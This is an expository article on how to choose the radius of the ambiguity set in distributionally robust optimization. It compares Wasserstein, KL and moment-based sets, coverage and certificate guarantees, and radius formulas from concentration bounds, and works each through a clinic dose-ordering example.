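# How to choose the size of the ambiguity set in distributionally robust planning

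## What the radius does and what it can guarantee

Distributionally robust optimization is a method for choosing a plan when the exact probabilities of its possible outcomes are unknown. An ordinary optimizer estimates one probability distribution from data and picks the plan with the lowest expected cost under that estimate. A distributionally robust planner considers a set of distributions around the estimate and picks the plan with the lowest worst-case expected cost over that set. The idea goes back to 1958, when Herbert Scarf studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the field, which has uses in portfolio selection, power systems, healthcare and machine learning.

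The radius is how far the ambiguity set extends from the estimate. A larger radius protects the plan against larger errors in the estimate, but it usually makes the plan more expensive if the estimate was already good.

### Why the estimate alone misleads

Any distribution estimated from data underestimates the cost of some plans and overestimates the cost of others. An optimizer that picks the plan with the lowest estimated cost therefore tends to pick one whose cost is underestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its usual name. Its simplest example has three alternatives, each with a true value of exactly zero, and three independent, unbiased estimates with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the true value of the alternative that looks best falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

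The same thing happens when the estimate is a sample average. The average cost over the data is an unbiased estimate of the expected cost of any fixed plan, but its minimum over all plans is too low on average, because the expectation of a minimum is never higher than the minimum of the expectations. More data shrink this gap, but *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) points out that the probability of an overoptimistic prediction does not vanish as the sample grows.

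A small example makes this concrete. A clinic orders doses for a daily demand somewhere between 0 and 100. It pays 4 for each dose short and 1 for each dose left over, so an order of $x$ against a demand of $d$ costs

$$h(x,d) = 4\max(d-x,0) + \max(x-d,0).$$

One more dose saves 4 if demand exceeds the order and wastes 1 if it does not. The clinic should keep adding doses until the chance that the order suffices reaches 80%, so the best order is the 80th percentile of demand. Suppose the clinic recorded demands of 30, 35, 45, 50, 60 and 70 over six days and treats each as equally likely. The best order is then 60, at a predicted cost of 20 a day.

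Now suppose that these records describe demand correctly for 90% of days, and that on the other 10% an outbreak pushes demand to 100. The chance that six days of records include no outbreak is 53%. The order of 60 then costs an average of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 160 = 34 a day, 70% more than predicted. An order of 70 would have been best, at an average of 31.5 a day.

### The min-max problem and the three families of sets

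The estimate at the centre is the nominal distribution, $\hat P$. For the clinic it is the empirical distribution, which puts probability 1/6 on each record. The ambiguity set $\mathcal P$ is the collection of distributions against which the plan has protection. The planner solves

$$\min_{x}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E_Q[h(x,Z)],$$

where $Z$ is the uncertain quantity, here demand. The result is a plan together with a number, the robust value: the worst expected cost of that plan over the set. Three families of sets account for most of the practice.

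The Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$, in the form that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, brought into wide use, is

$$\{Q : W(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon\},\qquad W(Q,\hat P)=\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{\pi}\|Z-\hat Z\|,$$

where $\pi$ runs over the joint distributions of $Z$ and $\hat Z$ with marginals $Q$ and $\hat P$. In plain words, it contains every distribution that one can reach from the nominal distribution by shifting probability an average distance of at most $\varepsilon$. The radius has the units of the data, so a radius of 5 means five doses.

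The KL ball, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

$$\{Q : \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P)\le r\},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P)=\mathbb E_Q\!\left[\log\frac{dQ}{d\hat P}\right].$$

The KL ball contains the distributions that reweight the nominal outcomes without changing their odds too much. It never adds a new outcome, which is a serious limit for the clinic because no record shows a demand of 100. From a radius of log 6, about 1.79, the ball holds every reweighting of the six records, and the planner orders 62 with a robust value of 32. The true cost of that order is 33.5, so even the largest KL ball gives the clinic a bound that is too low. Swapping the two arguments of the divergence gives a different set, which Kuhn and colleagues call the likelihood ambiguity set. This set can include distributions with unseen outcomes, and it contains the clinic's true distribution from a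 radius of about 0.11. A KL radius is therefore ambiguous unless the direction is also stated.

A moment-based set constrains averages and leaves the rest of the distribution free. In the version of Delage and Ye, with estimated mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$, it contains every distribution on the possible outcomes that satisfies

$$(\mathbb E_Q[Z]-\hat\mu)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbb E_Q[Z]-\hat\mu)\le\gamma_1,\qquad \mathbb E_Q[(Z-\hat\mu)(Z-\hat\mu)^{\top}]\preceq\gamma_2\hat\Sigma.$$

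That is, the mean lies near its estimate, and the spread around that estimate is at most $\gamma_2$ times the estimated spread. The pair $(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$ controls the size of the set, as a radius would, but it cannot shrink the set to the nominal distribution alone, because very different distributions can share a mean and a variance. With $\gamma_1=0$ and $\gamma_2=1$, the clinic's planner orders about 59 and reports a robust value of 27.5, compared with a nominal cost of 20. Kuhn and colleagues conclude more generally that even exact knowledge of the moments does not bring the robust value down to the true optimum.

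*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) combines several ambiguity sets in one problem, and the sets may come from different families.

### From radius zero to a radius that ignores the data

The clinic's problem is small enough to solve by hand when the ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball and demand is between 0 and 100. The last three columns use the outbreak distribution, which the clinic does not know.

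| Radius (doses) | Order | Robust value | True expected cost | Robust value high enough? | True distribution in the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 | 34 | no | no |
| 2 | 60 | 28 | 34 | no | no |
| 4 | 60 | 36 | 34 | yes | no |
| 6 | 60 | 44 | 34 | yes | yes |
| 10 | 84 | 49 | 38.5 | yes | yes |
| 50 | 80 | 80 | 36.5 | yes | yes |

At radius zero, the set contains only the nominal distribution, and the robust plan is the ordinary one. As the radius grows, the worst-case distribution shifts probability from the busiest recorded days toward 100 doses. Each dose of that shift costs 4, so the robust value rises as 20 + 4ε. Until the radius reaches about 6.3, this changes the clinic's forecast but not its order, which stays at 60. The order then jumps to 84, so a shortage can't exceed 16 doses, and each further unit of radius adds only 1 to the robust value.

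The ceiling on demand causes that jump. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) treats a newsvendor with the same 4-to-1 costs but no limit on demand. There, increasing the radius raises the robust value but never changes the order quantity. A plan described as "robust at radius 10" may therefore be the same as the plan at radius zero, so it helps to compare the two.

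At a radius of 41, the records stop affecting the order. The ball by then includes a distribution with an 80% chance of no demand and a 20% chance of a demand of 100, under which every order has an expected loss of exactly 80. The planner's best choice is to order 80 doses, which gives a loss of 80 at either extreme of demand. A different six records would have led to the same order once the radius was large enough. This is classical robust optimization, which uses only the range of possible outcomes. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) shows that a radius at least as large as the greatest distance between two possible outcomes is always enough for this to happen. For the clinic that distance is 100, well above the radius at which the records stop affecting the order.

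As the radius grows, the order rises from 60 to 84 and then falls to 80, so a larger radius does not always mean a larger order.

### Three things a radius can be for

People who choose a radius want different things from it, and the table already shows them coming apart.

One goal is coverage, which means that over random data sets the ambiguity set contains the true distribution with high probability, say $1-\beta$. In the clinic's case, the true distribution is 5.2 doses from the nominal one (a tenth of the probability moves by 51.7 doses on average), so for this data set any radius of at least 5.2 doses is large enough to include it.

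Another goal concerns only the chosen plan's robust value. The certificate is the claim that the plan's true expected cost is no higher than this value, and its reliability is the probability, again over random data sets, that the claim is true. *From Data to Decisions (2017)* uses the complement, the probability that the true expected cost exceeds the robust value, and calls it out-of-sample disappointment. In the example, the certificate becomes true at a radius of 3.5, where the robust value, 20 + 4ε, reaches the true expected cost of 34.

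The remaining goal is a low true cost, without any guarantee. The clinic could choose any radius below 6.3 for this, including zero, since they all lead to the same order of 60. Beyond 6.3, its true cost rises from 34 to 38.5. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data* (2021) describes low true cost and low disappointment as directly competing goals. According to Kuhn and colleagues, statisticians mostly study excess risk, which is how far a plan's true cost exceeds that of the best possible plan, while operations researchers mostly study disappointment.

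A single radius can guarantee all of these at once. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) sets one radius and derives from it coverage, a valid certificate and a bound on excess risk. The bound on excess risk includes the radius, though, so a larger radius gives more protection but a weaker guarantee on cost. Guo proves a similar bound for Wasserstein balls. If the cost changes by at most $L$ per unit of the uncertain quantity, and the set contains the true distribution, the excess cost is at most $L$ times the sum of the radius and the distance between the nominal and true distributions. For the clinic at radius 6, this gives a bound of 4 × (6 + 5.2), or about 45. The actual excess is 34 − 31.5 = 2.5, so the bound holds but is too loose to tell us much about how good the plan is.

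In a report, "90% coverage" can mean either reliability or containment of the true distribution. The two call for different radii, so it is easy to misjudge another person's radius. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) selects radii by "empirical certificate coverage", the share of validation batches on which the robust value was high enough, with a target of 90%. This measures reliability on finite batches, which the paper distinguishes from containment.

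### Coverage implies the certificate

The standard argument for a certificate takes three lines. Let $P$ be the true distribution and $\hat x$ the chosen plan.

1. With probability at least $1-\beta$ over data sets, $P$ belongs to $\mathcal P$.
2. Whenever it does, $\mathbb E_P[h(\hat x,Z)]\le\max_{Q\in\mathcal P}\mathbb E_Q[h(\hat x,Z)]$, because the maximum over a set is at least the value at any member.
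3. The right-hand side is the robust value, so the certificate is true with probability at least $1-\beta$.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove their finite-sample guarantee this way, using a concentration bound to establish the first line. The argument holds for any kind of set, wherever its centre lies. Guo can therefore replace the empirical distribution with the output of a predictive model, and only the first line needs a new proof.

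The second line also holds for every plan and every cost function, not only for $\hat x$. Kuhn and colleagues state the theorem in this general form, so the worst-case cost bounds the true cost of all plans simultaneously on the same 95% of data sets. The guarantee therefore does not weaken when a planner searches through many plans.

### Why the converse fails

Coverage requires the true distribution to lie in the ambiguity set, but the certificate requires only that the plan cost no more under the true distribution than under the worst distribution in the set. The certificate can therefore hold without coverage, either because the true distribution differs from the nominal one in a way that is harmless to the plan or because the set already contains a distribution that is worse for it. In the clinic example at radius 4, the outbreak distribution is 5.2 away and so outside the set, but an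 order of 60 costs 34 under it and 36 under some distributions in the set.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn list this among the reasons a radius that guarantees coverage tends to be larger than necessary. Guo states it as a proposition. At every radius, the certificate is true whenever the ambiguity set contains the true distribution. So any radius with 95% coverage has at least 95% reliability, and the smallest radius that gives a reliable certificate is never larger than the smallest one that gives coverage.

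KL balls show most clearly how large the difference can be. If the true distribution is continuous, a KL ball around the empirical distribution contains it with probability zero, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn observe, since every member of the ball puts all its weight on the recorded values. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) notes that a divergence ball may cover the truth with small or even zero probability and still deliver the statistical guarantee that coverage was supposed to provide. This is possible because a well-chosen ball can still bound an expected cost, through a link to the statistical theory of empirical likelihood. The guarantee concerns repeated data sets, so it is consistent with the clinic's bad luck in having six records with no outbreak.

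The smaller radius is specific to one problem. Guo points out that it depends on the cost function and the available plans, whereas a radius with coverage works for any cost function and any set of plans. If the clinic's shortage penalty changes, a radius tuned to the certificate needs to be retuned.

A larger radius can also make the certificate less reliable. Coverage cannot fall as the radius grows, because the larger ball contains the smaller one, but reliability can, because the plan changes with the radius. Suppose that nobody comes to the clinic on three days in ten and that the other days follow the records. At radius 6 the order is 60, and its true cost of 32 is below the robust value of 44, so the certificate is true. At radius 7 the order is 84, and its true cost of about 50 is above the robust value of 46, so the certificate is false. Increasing the radius slightly for safety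 is sound if the radius already has coverage, but can backfire if it has only a reliable certificate. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* therefore solves the decision problem again at every candidate radius and does not assume that larger ones do better.

### What the 95% is a probability of

So far every probability has been frequentist, meaning that it is taken over possible data sets and describes the recipe that turns data into a set. If many clinics with the same true demand distribution each recorded six days and applied the recipe, at least 95 in 100 would get a set that contains that distribution. The frequentist reading gives no probability that this clinic's own set contains the true distribution, because it either does or does not.

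A Bayesian 95% guarantee applies to the particular ambiguity set the analyst has built. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible true distributions, and updates it on the data to get a posterior. Under that posterior, the set has a 95% probability of containing the true distribution. *Bayesian distributionally robust variational inequalities* (2025) defines the two guarantees separately for this reason.

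Frequentist and Bayesian radii can differ a good deal. Suppose the clinic knows the pattern of ordinary days and is unsure only how often outbreaks occur. After six days without an outbreak, it can rule out, at the frequentist 95% level, any outbreak rate above 39%, because at that rate the chance of six such days is only 5%. Covering every rate up to 39% takes a Wasserstein radius of 20.3. A Bayesian who starts with all rates equally likely puts 95% probability on rates below 35% and needs a radius of 18.0. With a prior equivalent to eighteen earlier days without an outbreak, the limit falls to 11% and the radius to 5.8. The first two radii lead to an order of 84, and the last to an order of 60.

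The smallest of these radii is enough if the true rate is 10%, and it saves money. But if the true rate is 20%, the true distribution lies 10.3 away, outside the set, whereas the frequentist recipe keeps its 95% coverage whatever the true rate is. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) finds the same trade-off in robust Markov decision processes, which are models of plans with many steps. If the prior is informative, sets built from a posterior can be much less conservative than sets built from Hoeffding's inequality, a concentration bound that uses no prior, though they take more computation. Whether using a prior really saves money depends on where the prior came from.

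### The choice that comes before any formula

The right radius depends on the goal it serves. Coverage is the right goal when several people will use the same set for different decisions, or when the costs may change after the set is fixed. Reliability is enough, and permits a smaller radius, when there is only one decision and a budget or safety limit depends on the robust value. A clinic that only wants low operating costs needs neither, and should compare radii by what the resulting plans cost on held-out data. In Guo's experiments, better calibrated sets did not automatically give better decisions, which suggests assessing the cost of plans separately from coverage and reliability.

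The confidence level is also a choice, and 95% is only a convention. Reliability limits how often the robust value is too low, but not by how much. One of Guo's bounds accounts for both. The expected excess cost is at most $2L$ times the average radius, plus the probability that the set misses the truth times the largest possible excess. For the clinic, $L$ is 4 and no order can cost more than 400 a day. Going from 95% to 99% coverage therefore cuts the second term from 20 to 4, while each extra dose of radius adds 8 to the first. By this rather loose bound, the higher confidence is worthwhile if it increases the average radius by less than two doses. The actual increase depends on the number of records and the family of sets.

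## Setting a Wasserstein radius from a concentration bound

A concentration bound limits the probability that a sample lies far from the distribution that produced it. An analyst can therefore use the number of records and a chosen confidence level to calculate the radius of a ball around the sample that contains the distribution with that confidence. Fournier and Guillin (2013) proved such a bound for every sample size and any number of dimensions in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn based their radius formula on this bound.

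### Solving the bound for the radius

The analyst first has to assume something about extreme outcomes, because no sample can rule out a rare value far outside it. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn assume light tails, meaning that for some exponent $a>1$

$$A=\mathbb E_P\left[\exp(\|Z\|^a)\right]<\infty.$$

Every bounded quantity meets this condition. The exponential distribution fails it, as does anything with a heavier tail. Given light tails and $n$ independent records of an $m$-dimensional quantity, the bound is

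$$\Pr\{W(P,\hat P)\ge\varepsilon\}\le\begin{cases}c_1\exp(-c_2\,n\,\varepsilon^{\max\{m,2\}}) & \text{if }\varepsilon\le 1,\\ c_1\exp(-c_2\,n\,\varepsilon^{a}) & \text{if }\varepsilon>1,\end{cases}$$

with a slightly more complicated version for $m=2$. The right-hand side limits the probability that the true distribution lies outside the ball. Setting it equal to the allowed failure probability $\beta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the radius:

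$$\varepsilon_n(\beta)=\begin{cases}\left(\dfrac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/\max\{m,2\}} & \text{if } n\ge \log(c_1/\beta)/c_2,\\[2ex]\left(\dfrac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/a} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A ball of this radius has coverage of at least $1-\beta$, and the certificate follows from coverage.

The records alone are not enough to evaluate this formula. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on $a$, $A$ and $m$, and $A$ is an expectation under the true distribution. The largest outcomes dominate $A$, so a sample average estimates it poorly. $A$ also depends heavily on the units. With $a=1.1$, a demand of 100 doses contributes about $10^{69}$ to $A$ if the clinic counts in doses, but only 2.7 if it counts in hundreds of doses. Anyone who uses the formula should therefore rescale the data first.

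Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that $c_1$ and $c_2$ can be computed from Fournier and Guillin's proof, but that the resulting ball misses the true distribution with probability far below $\beta$. The formula also uses nothing about the records except their number. They recommend tuning the radius in practice by resampling or cross-validation. If a report justifies its radius by this formula without giving the values of $a$, $A$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ it used, the theorem supports only the rate at which the radius shrinks, not its size.

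Heavier tails make the rate itself worse. *Causal Partial Identification via Conditional Optimal Transport* (2025) restates another of Fournier and Guillin's theorems, which requires only that $\mathbb E\|Z\|^k$ be finite for some $k>1$. The theorem bounds the average Wasserstein distance between the empirical and true distributions by an unspecified constant times the sum of two terms. The first is $n^{-1/2}$ in one dimension, $n^{-1/2}\log(1+n)$ in two, and $n^{-1/m}$ in $m\ge 3$. The second, $n^{-(k-1)/k}$, comes from the tails. If demand has a finite moment of order 1.5 but none much higher, the tail term is $n^{-1/3}$, and halving the bound takes eight times the data even in one dimension. Using Markov's inequality to turn the bound on the average into a 95% radius then multiplies it by 20.

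### A radius for the clinic with every constant known

The clinic can avoid all of these unknowns, because its demand is a single number between 0 and 100. In one dimension the Wasserstein distance is the area between two distribution functions:

$$W(P,\hat P)=\int_0^{100}|F(t)-\hat F(t)|\,dt\;\le\;100\,\max_t|F(t)-\hat F(t)|.$$

Here $F(t)$ is the true probability that demand is at most $t$, and $\hat F(t)$ is the share of recorded days on which it was. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the largest gap between the two functions for any distribution and any number of independent records:

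$$\Pr\left\{\max_t|F(t)-\hat F(t)|>s\right\}\le 2e^{-2ns^2}.$$

Setting the right side to $\beta$ gives a radius with no unknown constants,

$$\varepsilon=100\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\beta)}{2n}}.$$

At 95% confidence, this radius is 19.2 doses for 50 records, 6.1 for 500, and 55.4 for the clinic's six. The records stop affecting the order once the radius reaches 41 doses, so a clinic that insists on this guarantee after six days has to plan as if it had no records.

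More records help, but slowly. For the table below, we assume that the records match the true distribution exactly, including outbreaks, so the best order is 70.

| Days of records | 95% radius | Order | Robust value | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 55.4 | 80 | 80 | 36.5 |
| 50 | 19.2 | 88 | 59.7 | 40.5 |
| 500 | 6.1 | 88 | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| 2,500 | 2.7 | 70 | 42.4 | 31.5 |

The certificate holds in every row, and the robust value falls steadily as records accumulate, but the plan does not improve steadily. With 500 perfectly representative records, the clinic still pays 29% more than it needs to, and more than it would have paid by ignoring the records and ordering 80. The planner returns to ordering 70 only when the radius falls below 3 doses, which takes about 2,050 days.

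About 5 doses of the 19.2-dose radius are slack in the inequality, and much of the rest protects against demand patterns that the clinic may consider absurd. With 50 records from the outbreak distribution, the average distance between the records and the true distribution is only about 3 doses. If demand were instead either 0 or 100 with equal probability, the distance would be 100 times the error in the recorded share of days with demand of 100, and 95% coverage would require a radius of 14. A radius that depends only on the range and the number of records must therefore be at least 14 to give 95% coverage for every possible demand pattern.

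Under the formula, raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases the radius from 19.2 to 23.0 doses with 50 records, and from 6.1 to 7.3 with 500. By Guo's rough bound on excess cost, the higher level is worthwhile for the clinic if it adds less than two doses to the radius. That favors 95% with 50 records and 99% with 500.

All of this assumes the records are independent and come from the distribution the clinic will face. If demand drifts and recent days get more weight, $n$ no longer measures how much information the sample holds.

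### What the radius adds to the robust value

A planner cannot search through every distribution in a Wasserstein ball, but it does not need to. A duality theorem, which Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, present in general form, replaces the search by a minimization over one number:

$$\max_{W(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_Q[h(x,Z)]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\left\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \sup_{z\in\Xi}\big[h(x,z)-\lambda\|z-\hat z_i\|\big]\right\}.$$

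Here $\hat z_i$ is the $i$-th record, $\Xi$ is the set of possible outcomes, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving probability. For a given $\lambda$, each record moves to the outcome where the extra cost to the clinic minus the penalty is greatest. At the best $\lambda$, the moves use up exactly the budget $\varepsilon$.

Suppose first that demand has no upper limit. Each dose of extra demand above the order costs the clinic 4, and no change in demand ever costs more than 4 per dose. If $\lambda$ is below 4, moving a record upward pays at any distance, and the bracket is infinite. If $\lambda$ is 4 or more, no move pays, and each record stays where it is. The minimum is therefore at $\lambda=4$, and the robust value of every order $x$ is

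$$\mathbb E_{\hat P}[h(x,Z)]+4\varepsilon.$$

The second term is the same for every order quantity, so the radius never changes the order quantity in Guo's newsvendor problem, which has no limit on demand.

The penalty is at most the radius times the slope, the largest change in cost per unit change in the uncertain quantity. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, gives conditions under which the penalty equals this product: the outcomes must be unbounded, and the cost must keep its steepest slope far from the data. A larger radius then changes the plan only if different plans have different slopes, as different portfolios do. If the distance between two sets of returns is the sum of the absolute differences, the slope of a portfolio's loss is its largest weight, so a larger radius favors spreading money more evenly.

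A ceiling on demand changes the clinic's problem because it limits how far a record can move. With the six original records and a radius of 10, an order of 60 still incurs the full penalty of 40, since the days with demands of 60 and 70 have enough room to move up. An order of 84 is above every recorded demand, so moving the busiest day from 70 to 100 replaces 14 leftover doses, which cost 14, with 16 missing doses, which cost 64. That adds 50 over a distance of 30, or 1.67 per dose. The penalty for an order of 84 is about 13, and the reduction from 40 more than offsets its higher nominal cost.

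The order also depends on the ceiling set on possible outcomes. If the clinic set it at 200 instead of 100, the same six records would lead to an order of 60 for radii up to 26.3 and an order of 144 for larger radii. Analysts often enter such limits as a formality, but they deserve as much scrutiny as the radius.

Costs that grow faster than linearly cause the opposite problem. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give the example of a cost equal to the square of an unbounded quantity, with all the probability at zero. Moving a probability of $\varepsilon/\rho$ by a distance of $\rho$ uses up the whole radius $\varepsilon$ and adds $\varepsilon\rho$ to the expected cost. Since $\rho$ can be arbitrarily large, the robust value is infinite at every positive radius. Such problems need a ceiling or a different distance. One alternative measures moves by their root mean square, which gives long moves more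 weight. Gao shows that, for smooth costs, the penalty is then close to the radius times the root-mean-square slope of the cost over the records. This average usually differs between plans, so the radius can change which plan is chosen even without a ceiling.

### Why more dimensions need so much more data

In three or more dimensions, the Fournier–Guillin radius shrinks as $n^{-1/m}$. Halving it takes $2^m$ times as much data, which is 8 times in three dimensions and 1,024 times in ten.

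A better inequality would not fix this. Kuhn and colleagues point to a result from quantization theory, which studies how well a few points can approximate a distribution. When the true distribution is continuous, even the closest distribution on $n$ points is a distance of order $n^{-1/m}$ away, even if someone who knows the true distribution chooses the points. A random sample already achieves this rate, so no choice of $n$ points improves on it by more than a constant factor.

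Suppose the clinic belongs to a group of ten, with independent demands spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the group wants one ambiguity set for all of them. Let the distance between two days be the largest difference in demand at any single clinic. A thousand recorded days are then points in a ten-dimensional cube, and most new days are far from all of them. A volume calculation shows that any distribution on a thousand points is at least 22.8 doses from the true distribution in Wasserstein distance. Halving this limit would take 1,024,000 days of records, or about 2,800 years.

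The trouble lies in the average distance between sample and truth, not in the luck of a particular sample. If no two outcomes are further apart than $D$, changing one record changes the Wasserstein distance by at most $D/n$. A standard inequality for such functions then gives the radius

$$\varepsilon=\big(\text{a bound on the average distance}\big)+D\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\beta)}{2n}}.$$

The number of dimensions enters the second term only through $D$, so requiring more confidence increases the radius fairly little, even in high dimensions. *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (Fournier, 2022) gives explicit bounds for the first term, which makes this approach more practical than the formula with $c_1$ and $c_2$.

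The textbook *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) includes a bound with no explicit dependence on dimension. Its failure probability is $\exp(-n\varepsilon^2/(2B^2))$, which would give a radius of $B\sqrt{2\log(1/\beta)/n}$. For a continuous distribution in three or more dimensions, $B$ cannot stay fixed as $n$ grows, because the radius would eventually fall below the limit from quantization. Before using a radius of this form in a high-dimensional problem, a reader should check what $B$ contains and which distributions the bound covers.

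Often the decision does not need the full joint distribution. The group's total cost is the sum of the clinics' ten costs, so its expectation depends only on the distribution of demand at each clinic. The one-dimensional formula, with the 5% failure probability divided among the ten clinics, gives a radius of 5.5 doses for each after a thousand days, less than a quarter of the smallest radius possible for a joint ball. Two lines of research extend this idea to problems that do not separate as cleanly, and both give a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$.

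### Profile inference: covering the best plan

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy, in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016), replace the true distribution as the target. They ask for a ball that contains at least one distribution, true or not, under which the truly best plan is optimal. For each plan $x$ they define a profile function,

$$R_n(x)=\inf\{W(Q,\hat P): x\text{ is an optimal plan under }Q\}.$$

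This is the smallest radius at which $x$ becomes a plausible answer. In least-squares regression, for example, a set of coefficients is optimal under $Q$ when its prediction errors are uncorrelated with the inputs, so $R_n$ measures how far the data must move to remove the correlation. If $x^*$ is the true best plan, the 95% radius is the 95th percentile of $R_n(x^*)$ over random data sets. At that radius, the plans that are optimal for some distribution in the ball form a 95% confidence region for $x^*$. *Distributionally Robust Learning* explains that when the method measures transport by distance to the power $t$, the radius is the $t$-th root of the percentile.

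The profile function is easy to compute for the clinic's six records. The best order under the true distribution is 70. That order is optimal under $Q$ if demand is below 70 on at most 80% of days and at or below 70 on at least 80%. In the records, demand was below 70 on five days in six, or 83.3%. Moving the extra 3.3% of probability from 60 to 70 is enough, and this is a Wasserstein distance of a third of a dose. The radius would have to be 5.2 doses to cover the true distribution itself.

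The smaller radius gives a weaker guarantee. At a radius of a third of a dose, the planner still orders 60 and reports a robust value of 21.3, while the true cost is 34. The ball contains a distribution under which 70 is the best order, but this doesn't make the certificate true or lead the planner to order 70. A radius from profile inference therefore cannot justify a budget or safety limit without a separate argument.

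The guarantee is also asymptotic. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy derive the $n^{-1/2}$ order by letting the number of records grow while the dimension stays fixed. The percentile depends on the unknown true distribution and the unknown $x^*$, so the analyst estimates it from a limiting distribution. Gao objects that the asymptotic guarantee leaves out the case where people most want robustness, when there are few records relative to the number of dimensions.

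### Gao's bound: covering the costs

Gao still aims for the certificate but no longer requires the ambiguity set to contain the true distribution. To see the reasoning for a single plan, suppose the clinic fixed an order of 70 before collecting any data. The order's average cost over 50 recorded days would have a standard error of about 4.6, so adding 7.5 to the average would give an upper bound on the true cost that holds on roughly 95% of data sets. The Wasserstein penalty for this order is 4 per dose of radius, so a radius of 1.9 doses would be enough, which is a tenth of the radius needed to contain the true distribution.

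The dimension of the data plays no role in this argument, because the analyst is estimating one expected cost and not a whole distribution. But the planner picks the order after seeing the data, so because of the optimizer's curse the bound has to hold for all plans at once. Gao proves that with a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, and with high probability,

$$\mathbb E_P[h(x,Z)]\le\max_{W(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_Q[h(x,Z)]+\text{a remainder of order }1/n$$

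for every plan $x$ simultaneously. The result holds for finite samples, and it applies both to the average distance that the clinic uses and to the root-mean-square version.

To get the $n^{-1/2}$ radius, Gao assumes that the costs have limited slopes or limited changes in slope, and that the collection of plans is not too rich, in a sense defined in learning theory. Gao also assumes that the true distribution satisfies a transportation-information inequality, which implies tails about as light as those of a normal distribution. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024), in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, remark that these assumptions are hard to verify. The certificate holds only after the analyst adds the remainder to the robust value, so quoting the radius without the remainder slightly overstates the theorem.

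For some problems, Nietert and colleagues offer conditions that are easier to check. If every cost depends on the data only through $k$ linear combinations, as when a prediction uses a few weighted sums of many inputs, then a radius that shrinks as $n^{-1/k}$ is enough for $k$ of three or more, and $n^{-1/2}$ is enough for smaller $k$. They assume only that the true distribution has a bounded covariance. They use an ordinary Wasserstein ball in all $m$ dimensions, which need not contain the true distribution. They guarantee a small excess cost over the best plan, at most a constant times the best plan's slope times the radius. This guarantee suits an organization that wants a good plan, but it does not certify the robust value.

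### Reshaping the set

Three papers from 2026 change the shape of the ambiguity set so that less of it goes to waste.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* drops the geometric distance. Its set contains every distribution $Q$ with

$$\mathbb E_Q[h(z,Z)]-\mathbb E_{\hat P}[h(z,Z)]\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every available plan }z,$$

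together with a limit on the second moment. The radius is now an amount of money, and the true distribution belongs to the set as soon as the records do not understate any plan's expected cost by more than $\varepsilon$. This turns the relaxed goal of Gao's theorem into full coverage, but of a set made for one decision problem.

To compute the radius, the analyst starts from a bound for one fixed plan and then extends it to a fine grid of plans. Let $g(\log(1/\delta))/\sqrt n$ be the largest understatement for a single plan, with failure probability $\delta$. The radius for all plans is

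$$\varepsilon=\frac1{\sqrt n}\left[g\!\left(p\log(1+2RL\sqrt n)+\log\frac1\delta\right)+2\right],$$

where $p$ is the number of decision variables, $R$ bounds the size of a plan, and $L$ limits how fast its expected cost changes with the plan. The dimension of the data does not affect the exponent of $n$. The theorem needs costs made of linear pieces, a bounded set of plans, and a second-moment limit that the true distribution really satisfies.

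The better rate does not always give a smaller radius. For one clinic with 50 independent records and daily costs between 0 and 400, the formula gives a radius of about 137 a day, while the one-dimensional Wasserstein radius adds at most 4 × 19.2, or about 77. For the ten clinics with 1,000 records, the targeted radius is about 1,010 a day. Slope times radius for a joint Wasserstein ball is at least 912, so the targeted set has no clear advantage. With 10,000 records, the targeted radius is 333 and the Wasserstein figure is at least 724, so the better rate begins to help.

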